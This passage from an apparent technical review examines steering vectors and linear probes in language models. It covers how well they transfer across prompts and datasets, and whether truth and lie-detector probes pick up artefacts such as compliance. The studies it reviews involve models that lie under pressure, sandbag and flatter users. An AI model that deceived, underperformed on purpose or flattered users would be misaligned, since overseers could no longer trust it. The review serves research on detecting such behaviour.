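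### Two predictors of steering success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the data that predict how well a vector will steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the vector. The other is separability, which measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the vector's direction, relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(var⁺ + var⁻) / 2]

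If the two means are 4 units apart, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 1, and 1 when each has a standard deviation of 4. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour as a coherent direction.

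A vector also settles with fewer pairs when their differences point in similar directions. In the most steerable datasets, Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because differences that point in different directions cancel when averaged. In the formula above, t is therefore about 2² − 1 = 3 for the first group and more than 4² − 1 = 15 for the second. Vectors computed from two disjoint samples of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.97 for the first group and less than 0.87 for the second.

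This cancellation automatically produces part of the correlation with steering success. The individual differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets, so datasets whose differences agreed less gave shorter vectors. At the same steering strength, a shorter vector has a smaller effect, even if its direction is just as good. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a vector should not change the sign of its effect when steering is weak.

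Later work found similar correlations in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations from a known concept direction and many random background features. In this artificial data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction. They take this as evidence that steering works to the extent that the vector recovers the true direction.

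However, the background features in this simulation followed the same distribution in positive and negative examples, so the data contained no artefact and only noise could make the vector differ from the concept direction. In the two-coordinate example, benchmark A's vector is (2, 3), but the concept alone would give (2, 0). If the total variance is 4, the artefact raises the ratio from 4/4 = 1 to 13/4 = 3.25, while the cosine with the concept axis falls from 1 to 0.55. A high ratio shows that the positive and negative examples differ consistently, but they may differ in length rather than in the concept.

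### Splitting the data by source

Random subsets of a benchmark come from the same mixture of sources, so they share the peculiarities of those sources. A stricter test is to compute one vector from some of the sources and another from the rest, then compare the two.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, tested this on Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kuli ran recordings of ten speakers through the model and computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for that emotion. Kuli computed each direction twice, once from each half of the speakers.

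The two directions for angry speech had a cosine of 0.65, and the two for happy speech had a cosine of 0.60. But the angry direction from one half also had a cosine of 0.60 with the surprise direction from the other half. The happy direction had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise, so it resembled other speakers' surprise almost as closely as their happiness. Only sadness was clearly distinct, because the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

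Steering followed the same pattern. When Kuli steered towards anger, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy. Steering towards surprise gave 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happy, while steering towards sadness gave 0.65 for sad. A linear probe still distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with 68% accuracy for speakers it had not been trained on, against 33% by chance, so the activations contained distinctions that the steering vectors did not isolate.

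Some of the failure may come from Moshi's limited ability to produce these emotions. When it merely reproduced angry recordings, the classifier's score for anger fell to 40% of its original value. Kuli also tested only a compressed version of one model and used no human listeners.

Disjoint sources test more than random subsets because they expose variation that extra examples cannot remove. Let b be the variance between speakers and w the variance between recordings by the same speaker, both relative to the squared length of the direction that all speakers share. With S speakers and n recordings in each half, the cosine between the halves is roughly

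1 / (1 + b/S + w/n)

More recordings reduce w/n but leave b/S unchanged. Directions computed from two random subsets of recordings from the same speakers would share the b/S part, which would increase their agreement. If w/n is negligible, the cosine of 0.65 for angry speech implies that b is about 2.7. The direction from all ten speakers would then have a cosine of about 0.89 with a direction from an unlimited number of speakers.

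Text benchmarks also have sources. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors, for example, differed far more between the models that wrote the stories than between random halves of the stories. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the vector for each concept averages 500 differences, but these combine 100 questions with only five pairs of prompts, all written by GPT-5, so the sample size for prompt wording is five. If one language model wrote a whole benchmark from similar instructions, S is close to one, and resampling the questions cannot show how much that model's style affects the vector.

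A low cosine between directions from different sources doesn't always mean that they behave differently. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) studies directions that score answers by how much people prefer them, which are not steering vectors. Directions fitted to different splits of data from 941 users had a cosine of about 0.86, but those fitted to two separate halves of the users had a cosine of only 0.37. Even so, the scores that the two halves' directions gave to new answers had a correlation of 0.92. The direction fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the direction fitted to that other half. The two directions may differ mainly along dimensions in which real activations barely vary. Such differences hardly affect a score, but they could matter for steering, which moves activations along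 those dimensions too.

### Why a stable vector can still contain an artefact

Researchers who study image classifiers had already encountered both problems. They use concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate the activations of, for example, striped images from those of random images. (These are unrelated to Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors.) *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a concept activation vector is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The result also holds when the vector is a difference of means. The analysis keeps the striped images fixed, so it doesn't cover the variance that comes from choosing them.

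Using enough random images can make this part of the noise as small as a researcher likes, but the vector may still not match its label. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) showed that these vectors can also encode other concepts, so a vector labelled "striped" might also represent "red". Its case study on skin cancer found that the choice of negative images could substantially change what a vector meant. Drawing more images from the same negative set would not have revealed this.

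Noise is a serious problem for steering vectors computed from small samples. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples of a single prompt type varied enough to hide the differences between types. With several hundred pairs, noise explains little of the difference between prompt types. But an artefact does not shrink as the sample grows, so even a very stable vector may contain one.

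## Do vectors transfer between prompts and benchmarks?

A transfer test can expose an artefact that resampling misses, if the new setting keeps the concept but not the artefact. The smallest change researchers have tried is a new instruction around the same question. A larger one is new subject matter in the same format, and the largest is a second benchmark that other people built for the same concept, with its own questions, answer format and scoring.

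A vector that identifies a concept should still work on a second benchmark, while one that mostly reflects the benchmark it was computed from should fail or have the opposite effect. Only this test clearly distinguishes the two. If models encode concept and format separately, a new answer format should disrupt steering more than a new subject does. If many different vectors produce the same behaviour, vectors with low cosine similarity to each other may transfer equally well.

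### New instructions around the same question

In an early set of prompt tests in 2024, Tan and colleagues wrote two instructions for each of their 40 datasets, one that encourages the behaviour and one that discourages it. In the dataset about whether the model thinks it is unobserved, the encouraging instruction is "You believe you are not being watched by humans", and the discouraging one drops the "not". They put the instruction either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or at the start of the user's message.

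They tested four prompt shifts. In two, they computed the vector without any added instruction and applied it when the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they computed it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user did the opposite.

To measure transfer from setting A to setting B, they define

relative steerability = (steerability of A's vector in B) / (steerability of B's own vector in B)

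If A's vector has a steerability of 0.6 in B and B's own vector has 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75. A value of 1 means that A's vector steers as well in B as B's own, and a negative value usually means that it has the opposite effect there. Dividing by the steerability of B's own vector allows for settings that are hard to steer. For example, an instruction might push a model so far towards a behaviour that no vector can add much, which would lower both numbers. The researchers also rescaled the vectors to a common length and used the same seven strengths in every setting, so they didn't retune the strength for B.

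Datasets that were easy to steer in-distribution were usually easy to steer out-of-distribution too, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. Average steerability fell under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. The correlation between the two models' steerability across datasets also fell, from 0.769 in-distribution to 0.586 out-of-distribution.

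The questions still came from the same benchmarks, with the same A/B template and scoring, so any bias in steerability towards one answer letter could carry over. The results therefore show that vectors still work when the instructions change, but don't rule out artefacts.

Vectors transferred less well between settings in which the unsteered model behaved differently. The rank correlation between the gap in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. These figures exclude settings with a baseline steerability below 0.25, where the ratio would mostly be noise. The gap correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity between the two settings' vectors (−0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). An instruction that changes the model's behaviour a lot therefore tends to change the vector's direction, though it is harder to predict how much of the vector's effect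 will be lost.

Transfer between prompts matters because people mostly want to steer a model when it does not already behave as they wish. A developer might compute an honesty vector under a neutral prompt but need it most when a user is urging the model to lie.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors by optimisation instead of taking a difference of means. They trained each vector to make responses containing a concept more likely than ordinary ones when it was added, and less likely when its direction was removed from the activations. They then tested 20 simple rules about the form of a response, using the vector to suppress a behaviour while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt.

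On a scale from 0 to 2, the vector scored 0.870 in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 0.427 for a written instruction placed before the user's message and 0.171 for one placed after it. In Gemma-3-27B, the corresponding scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. In the smallest model, the vector scored higher than the better of the two written instructions (0.774) at layer 10, with 0.808, but lower at layer 20, with 0.557.

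Simple programs checked whether each response followed the rule, so that part of the score did not depend on a language model's judgement. But the comparison is between a vector and a prompt, so although it shows that a vector can still work when the user tries to counteract it, it does not show how much weaker the vector's effect becomes.

### New hints in the same questions

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) changed more of the prompt. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

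The researchers took multiple-choice questions and added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. They used four hints: the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, a block of XML metadata, a way to exploit the grader, and an unethical insider tip. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it mentioned the hint. This is a loose criterion, because a chain of thought can mention a hint that did not affect the answer.

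The main vectors were differences of means between responses that mentioned the hint and responses that didn't. A language model, gpt-5-nano, labelled the responses used to compute the vectors and also scored the test responses. The researchers gave every vector the same length and did not retune it for new settings. The effect of steering is

change in mentions = (converted − regressed) / n

where "converted" counts responses that mention the hint only with steering, and "regressed" counts those that mention it only without steering.

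Steering had little overall effect in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B. The table gives the results for Gemma-3 12B when the vector came from the same hint and dataset as the test.

| Dataset and hint | Layer | Converted | Regressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Stanford professor | 15 | 0.22 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| GPQA, XML metadata | 12 | 0.19 | 0.15 | +0.04 |
| GPQA, exploiting the grader | 7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
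| GPQA, unethical tip | 41 | 0.28 | 0.09 | +0.18 |
| BBH, Stanford professor | 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 | +0.10 |
| MMLU, Stanford professor | 10 | 0.29 | 0.03 | +0.26 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, BBH of reasoning puzzles and MMLU of exam questions in many subjects.

On GPQA, a vector computed from one hint worked about as well on a second hint as the second hint's own vector did, so relative steerability would be close to 1. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the target hint's own vector, but at only 0.11 with the transferred vector's effect on the hint it came from.

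The correlation of 0.87 is too high, because both effects were measured on the same questions and against the same unsteered responses, so the same chance fluctuations appear in both. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across random splits. They attribute the low value to small samples. After correcting for this, they calculate that the true correlation could be 1, but they describe the correction as imprecise for the hints.

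The vectors also had little effect to transfer. With about 140 test questions per hint, the 90% margin of error is roughly 0.08 to 0.09, so in the largest model only the unethical tip has an effect clearly above zero. For the other three hints, the test mostly checks whether a transferred vector has as little effect as the hint's own vector.

The vectors' directions give some evidence of a shared component. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the Stanford, XML and unethical hints had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The grader vector's cosines with these three were between −0.13 and −0.20, but it came from layer 7, while the others came from layers 12 to 41.

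When the researchers recomputed all four vectors at layer 24, using scripted responses that either mentioned or ignored the hint, the average cosine was 0.88. The early layer may therefore explain the exception, although responses written from templates also share wording that could raise the cosines. The average was also 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, where steering barely worked, so high agreement between vectors from different prompts does not guarantee that any of them will change behaviour.

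### New subject matter

Nguyen and colleagues also kept the Stanford hint and changed the dataset. How well a vector transferred again depended on the target dataset. A transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, and at 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it was computed from. Using separate halves of the questions reduced the first correlation to 0.75, which is still high.

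The best result was on MMLU in Gemma-3 12B, where the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 0.62 to 0.89. The model chose the hinted answer about as often with steering (0.35) as without it (0.32), so the vector did not just make the hint more persuasive. Among responses that gave the hinted answer, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 0.31 to 0.05. On GPQA, that share only fell from 0.39 to 0.37, although mentions rose from 0.55 to 0.62. Most of the extra mentions were in responses that hadn't followed the hint, so it is doubtful that they made the reasoning more faithful.

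The vectors from GPQA and MMLU had a cosine of 0.78. The paper reports a range of 0.72 to 0.91 for the vectors that align, but this includes a vector computed from all three datasets, which resembles the others partly because they share data. The BBH vector came from layer 3 and had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.17 with the rest, but it still increased mentions on MMLU.

The researchers add the BBH vector seven layers earlier than the MMLU vector, so later layers might turn it into something close to the MMLU vector. They also found that different ways of computing a vector worked about equally well, with four methods giving changes between +0.24 and +0.28 on MMLU. On GPQA, vectors trained by optimisation were almost at right angles to the difference-of-means vectors. These results fit the view that many vectors can produce the same behaviour.

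They would also fit a less interesting explanation, that models mention the hint more often after almost any disturbance to their activations. This would explain why the source of a vector matters so little, and why Qwen's vectors from BBH and MMLU increased mentions on GPQA but not on their own datasets. Strength also made little difference, as increasing it from 2.5 to 7.5 left the change on MMLU between +0.26 and +0.28.

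If steering only made the model answer afresh, it should convert and regress similar numbers of responses. This is close to what happened with three of the hints on GPQA. On MMLU, however, steering converted 29% of responses and regressed only 3%, so something pushed the model towards mentioning the hint. The experiments did not include random vectors of the same length, which would show whether that push was specific to these vectors.

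The choice of layer also weakens the comparison between datasets. The researchers chose a layer separately for each combination of hint and dataset, so MMLU may have had the largest effect partly because of its layer. They chose the layer where a linear probe best predicted mentions on the test questions, but the probes overfitted, and the probes' accuracy did not predict how well steering worked.

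In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes that detect sycophancy transfer to new subjects, but not whether steering does. Their source dataset pairs a user's profile with a multiple-choice question that the user would presumably want answered in a certain way. They had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it in three increasingly sycophantic steps and three decreasingly sycophantic ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into 65,536 features, and kept those whose average activity never fell from one step to the next, either towards more sycophancy or towards less. Linear classifiers then used these features to sort replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting.

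The researchers tested the classifiers on three new sets of scenarios, about office life, culture and policy outside the United States. Their best classifier and one without the selected features both scored 98.3% on the original dataset. On the new sets, the best classifier scored between 98.3% and 100%, and the other scored between 90.0% and 96.7%.

Bohacek and colleagues attribute this difference to feature selection, but the two classifiers were of different types. When both were logistic regressions, the one with selected features scored 95.0% to 96.7% on the new sets and was slightly worse on the office scenarios. The probes' scores on the new sets are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each set had about 60 replies. A five-point gap would then be a difference of three replies.

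The behaviour that transferred was mostly flattery. A language model rated the replies for seven traits. The total activity of the selected features had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings for overt flattery, but only 0.03 with the ratings for conforming to the user's beliefs. In the new scenarios, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.16.

A probe could transfer almost perfectly to the new scenarios by detecting extravagant praise, without detecting whether the model agreed with the user, which most sycophancy benchmarks measure. In the training replies, flattery had already reached 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 by the first step towards sycophancy. Belief conformity averaged 1.68 at that step and fell to 0.96 by the third. The most sycophantic replies address the user with strings of titles and superlatives. The same rewriting procedure produced the replies to the new scenarios, so extravagant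 praise accompanied the "sycophantic" label there too.

The paper's steering results come from 50 scenarios in the original dataset. Setting selected features to zero reduced sycophancy more than adding contrastive features did, with scores of 0.33 and 0.45 respectively (lower is better). These results do not show whether the intervention works on other subjects.

### Separately built benchmarks

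AxBench, which Wu and colleagues used for their main experiments, comes closer to a change of benchmark. Its training examples were made for one concept at a time, such as terms related to apple trees, while its test instructions come from AlpacaEval, a separate collection of general requests. For each concept, the researchers sampled ten of these instructions, chose the best steering strength on five and reported the score on the other five. Because they retuned the strength on AlpacaEval instructions, a vector would not score lower for having the wrong length.

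The original training data also contained a mismatch that could put an artefact into a difference of means. Each concept had 72 responses that contained it and 72 that didn't, but the two groups answered different instructions. A difference of means over these examples gives

v = concept + (average effect of the first instructions − average effect of the second)

plus noise. If the first group happened to contain more requests for stories, for instance, the vector would include a push towards storytelling. Wu and colleagues generated ordinary responses to the first group's instructions, which gave them 72 matched pairs and made the term in brackets zero.

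The optimised vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on the AlpacaEval instructions in the two Gemma-2 models, on a scale from 0 to 2. Difference-of-means vectors scored between 0.16 and 0.32. The difference-of-means scores come from the earlier AxBench paper, and the newer vectors differ in their training method as well as their data, so the comparison doesn't show that mismatched instructions caused the lower scores. The scores also don't show how well either kind of vector worked on instructions like those it came from, so relative steerability can't be calculated. A low score could mean that a vector failed to transfer or that it was weak everywhere.

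The test also has more in common with the training data than its new instructions might suggest. A language model wrote the training responses to fit a short description of the concept, and another language model judged the test responses for the same concept. A vector that promoted a few obvious words, such as "apple" and "orchard", could do well on both the training data and the test.

The table sets out what each experiment changed and what it kept.

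| Experiment | What changed | What source and target shared | Strength retuned on the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour | benchmark, A/B template, scoring | no |
| Nguyen and colleagues, hints | hint | question collection, multiple-choice format, judge | no |
| Nguyen and colleagues, datasets | question collection | hint, multiple-choice format, judge | no |
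| Bohacek and colleagues | scenarios | procedure for writing and labelling replies | does not apply, since they tested probes |
| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | instructions | concept and its description | yes |

None of these experiments tests a vector from one benchmark on a second benchmark that different people built for the same trait, with a different format and scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues' datasets come from different research groups, but those groups wrote only the exam questions and puzzles. Nguyen and colleagues used the same hint and judge to measure faithfulness on all of them.

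Scherbakov and colleagues used a separate safety benchmark in their experiment with attack strings, but it did not measure the concepts the vectors were named after.

Steering vectors usually still work when the instruction changes but the questions stay the same, though they lose some of their effect, and the loss tends to grow as the model's behaviour changes. In the one model where steering for faithfulness worked reliably, it also worked with new hints and new subject matter, though the effect may not be specific to those vectors. Vectors that only encode artefacts of their benchmarks could also transfer this way, because the tests did not change the features most likely to act as artefacts.

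## Directions for truth and deception across datasets

Research on truth comes closer to testing vectors across separately built benchmarks, because many groups have built datasets of true and false statements or right and wrong answers, in different formats. If a model has one direction for truth, a direction computed from any of these datasets should separate true from false in the others.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from linear probes. Probes can test whether the difference between true and false text has the same direction in two datasets, which a concept-level steering vector for truth would require, but not whether adding that direction would make answers more truthful. Probes that use the difference of means as their weights are the most relevant to steering because they have the same direction as a steering vector computed from the same activations.

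### Training on one dataset or on 41

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using activations from selected attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat. A logistic regression probe, which adjusts its weights to fit the labels, classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, and a difference-of-means probe classified 77.1%. On eight other datasets, which covered factual questions, news summaries and story endings, the logistic regression probe averaged 54.4% and the difference-of-means probe 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3%, so the model had relevant information that the probes did not detect.

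The researchers then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets as before, which belonged to three other types. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for the difference of means. In another model, Mistral 7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77.1%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than their size.

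Recognising GPT-4's style, a possible artefact, doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for some of the training datasets and four of the test datasets, but the difference-of-means probe averaged 69.4% on those four and 71.5% on the other four, whose wrong answers came from the original collections.

### Evidence for task-specific directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using seven question-answering datasets. Three models answered questions about general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and a language model marked the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe that used the activation at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

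Probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, transferred well to each other and had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Most other pairs had cosine similarities below 0.5 and transferred poorly. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not solve this problem, and neither did replacing the linear probe with a system of 16 small neural networks. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes, with weights fitted to the target dataset, did worse than the probe trained on that dataset.

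Liu and colleagues gave the model answers as input, whereas Azizian's team labelled the model's own answers, including mistakes that the model may have represented as true. A direction for what the model represents as true would classify such a mistake as true. To detect the mistake, a probe needs signs of uncertainty, and these may differ between errors in recalling dates and errors in arithmetic. The results are therefore better evidence against a general direction for whether the model's answers are correct than against a general direction for truth.

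### Why a failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

Suppose that the average true activation minus the average false one in dataset i is

vᵢ = g + sᵢ

where g is the same in every dataset and sᵢ is specific to one. Let g have a length of 1 and each sᵢ a length of 3, all at right angles to one another. Suppose also that activations scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table gives the AUROC of difference-of-means probes under these assumptions, and under the same assumptions but without g.

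| Training data | Test data | AUROC if g exists | AUROC if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | new examples from A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A | B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| A and B | new examples from A or B | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 41 datasets | a new dataset | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A probe can transfer poorly between datasets even if a general direction g exists. Here, g alone would score 0.76 on every dataset, but a probe trained on A does little better than chance on B. The probe combines g with the larger direction s_A, which adds irrelevant variation to its scores on B.

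Success after joint training is just as ambiguous. A probe trained on both A and B does well on both even without g, because it contains the sum of two specific directions. Similarly, when Azizian's team added the weights of their seven probes, the sum worked about as well as a probe trained on all seven datasets together, and only slightly worse than each dataset's own probe.

Training on many datasets and testing on a new one distinguishes the two cases better, because averaging shrinks the dataset-specific parts and leaves the shared component g intact. Liu and colleagues' 70% on this test is evidence for a shared component. Azizian and colleagues also tested on held-out datasets, but with six training datasets the calculation gives an AUROC of only 0.67 even if g exists.

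### General and specific directions in the same model

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, some of which work in all domains, some in a few and some in only one. They tested the idea mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with ten datasets:

- Five cover types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as "Peter Pan can fly") and ethical.
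- One covers sycophantic lying. The model answers a science question, then answers it again after a user with impressive credentials has endorsed an option. Switching to the user's wrong option counts as a lie. In the matched control, the user endorses the model's original answer.
- One covers what they call expectation-inverted lying. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements count as lies because they go against that request.
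- Three come from earlier work on insider trading, deliberate underperformance (known as sandbagging) and role-play.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes also transferred well among the five types of truth. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But the probes for these five types scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored only about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

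The probe that scored 0.28 ranked true and false statements in the wrong order more often than not. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the low score does not mean it had learned nothing about truth. The reversal comes from its training labels, because a probe that has learned to flag true statements as lies will tend to do the same on other datasets.

A probe trained on all ten datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist, which is true in the sense that one direction classifies all ten datasets. But this direction can't represent literal truth, because true statements have opposite labels in the ordinary and the inverted data. Compliance would fit both, since a true statement complies with a request for a fact and violates a request to be dishonest, but it wouldn't fit the sycophancy data, where the model agrees with the user in both versions.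 The joint probe may therefore combine several features, as in the calculation above.

Better evidence for a spectrum comes from removing directions one at a time. The researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained again, which produced several general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction correctly classified 85% of logical statements and 100% of insider trading examples, with the other domains in between. After removing the shared directions, the researchers trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes still did well in their own domain but were near chance in the others. In a separate test, the researchers erased the information that distinguished true from false in one domain. The other domains' probes stayed accurate in their own domains, but some no longer transferred to certain other domains.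 The model therefore has some information about truth that is common to all these domains, some that is common to only a few, and some that is specific to one.

Ying and colleagues also question the use of ordinary cosine similarity to compare probes. They weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The fit is partly automatic, because the probe trained on the target dataset is almost perfect and any probe with similar scores must also do well. Even so, the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues report don't by themselves show that the truth directions are separate.

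The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may partly cause the separation between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods. Probes for the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B base model, before this training, and 0.62 after it.

### Different kinds of deception

Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. Ying and colleagues label a true statement a lie if the model is supposed to be playing a dishonest person. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. No probe can agree with both definitions when the model has been asked to say something false, so some probes may fail to transfer between datasets because the definition changes.

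Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how well a single probe detects deception in ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on short factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. They left out each statement's last five tokens so that the probe would detect the effect of the prompt, not whether the statement was true. They varied the wording to cover types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies.

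With the standard pair of prompts, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples from three of the datasets, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on the target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations clearly differed between honest and deceptive responses.

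Chance alone does not explain the differences between probes. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. But the type of deception in a dataset predicted the best probe only moderately well. On 16 new datasets, one for each type, the matching probe was among the top three in eight.

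Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive. The same figures would arise if the probes detected some other effect of the prompt, such as whether the response follows instructions. One of their examples suggests this second explanation. They told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about software problems as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified the same answer as honest. The example comes from a dataset that tests whether models lie about known facts under pressure, on which the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

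### Testing for artefacts in lie detectors

Von Klinski's team tested directly for compliance and other possible artefacts. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, including an astrologer and a medieval physician. They checked the responses by hand and kept 8,916.

In their basic test, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. A stricter version puts both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with the answer's probability, the persona's beliefs, and compliance, respectively. One compliance question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compares the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]".

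The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, using four earlier types of probe and the team's own.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or untruthful instructions (Zou and colleagues' method) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
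| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four earlier probes perform similarly when each answer has its own prompt, but the "Did you lie?" probe falls well below chance when the answers share a prompt. On the compliance test, all four nearly always rank the compliant wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one. In their training data, honest answers may usually also have complied with what the model had learned to do.

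To train their own probe, the researchers added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. They supplied both answers to each question and labelled them by their actual truth, so compliance no longer predicts the label throughout the training data. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because they designed the data with that problem in mind. Its score of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt is more impressive, because the training data contained only simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. This result suggests that a general truth direction was available and that the earlier datasets had mixed it with other features.

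A probe that passes tests for known artefacts may still be affected by others. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three artefact tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that their own probe could also fail because of features they haven't identified.

### Finding the part that transfers

If a probe combines a general direction with specific ones, removing the specific ones might help it transfer better. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging and two insider trading datasets, one in which the model reports its trade and one in which it confirms its account when questioned.

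The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They used labelled examples from each target to search for the components that gave the best transfer, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-play data. With about 15 components the score on the reports rose to 0.929, and with about 14 the score on sandbagging rose to 0.832. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transferred much better than the ordinary probe's.

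The search used labels from the target data, so a researcher could not use it to find the direction in advance. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model that had not seen the target data to describe the contrast in each component and rate how general it seemed. A probe that used the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports but 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing components this way helped, but on sandbagging it closed only a quarter of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best selection.

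### Perfect transfer with a shared template

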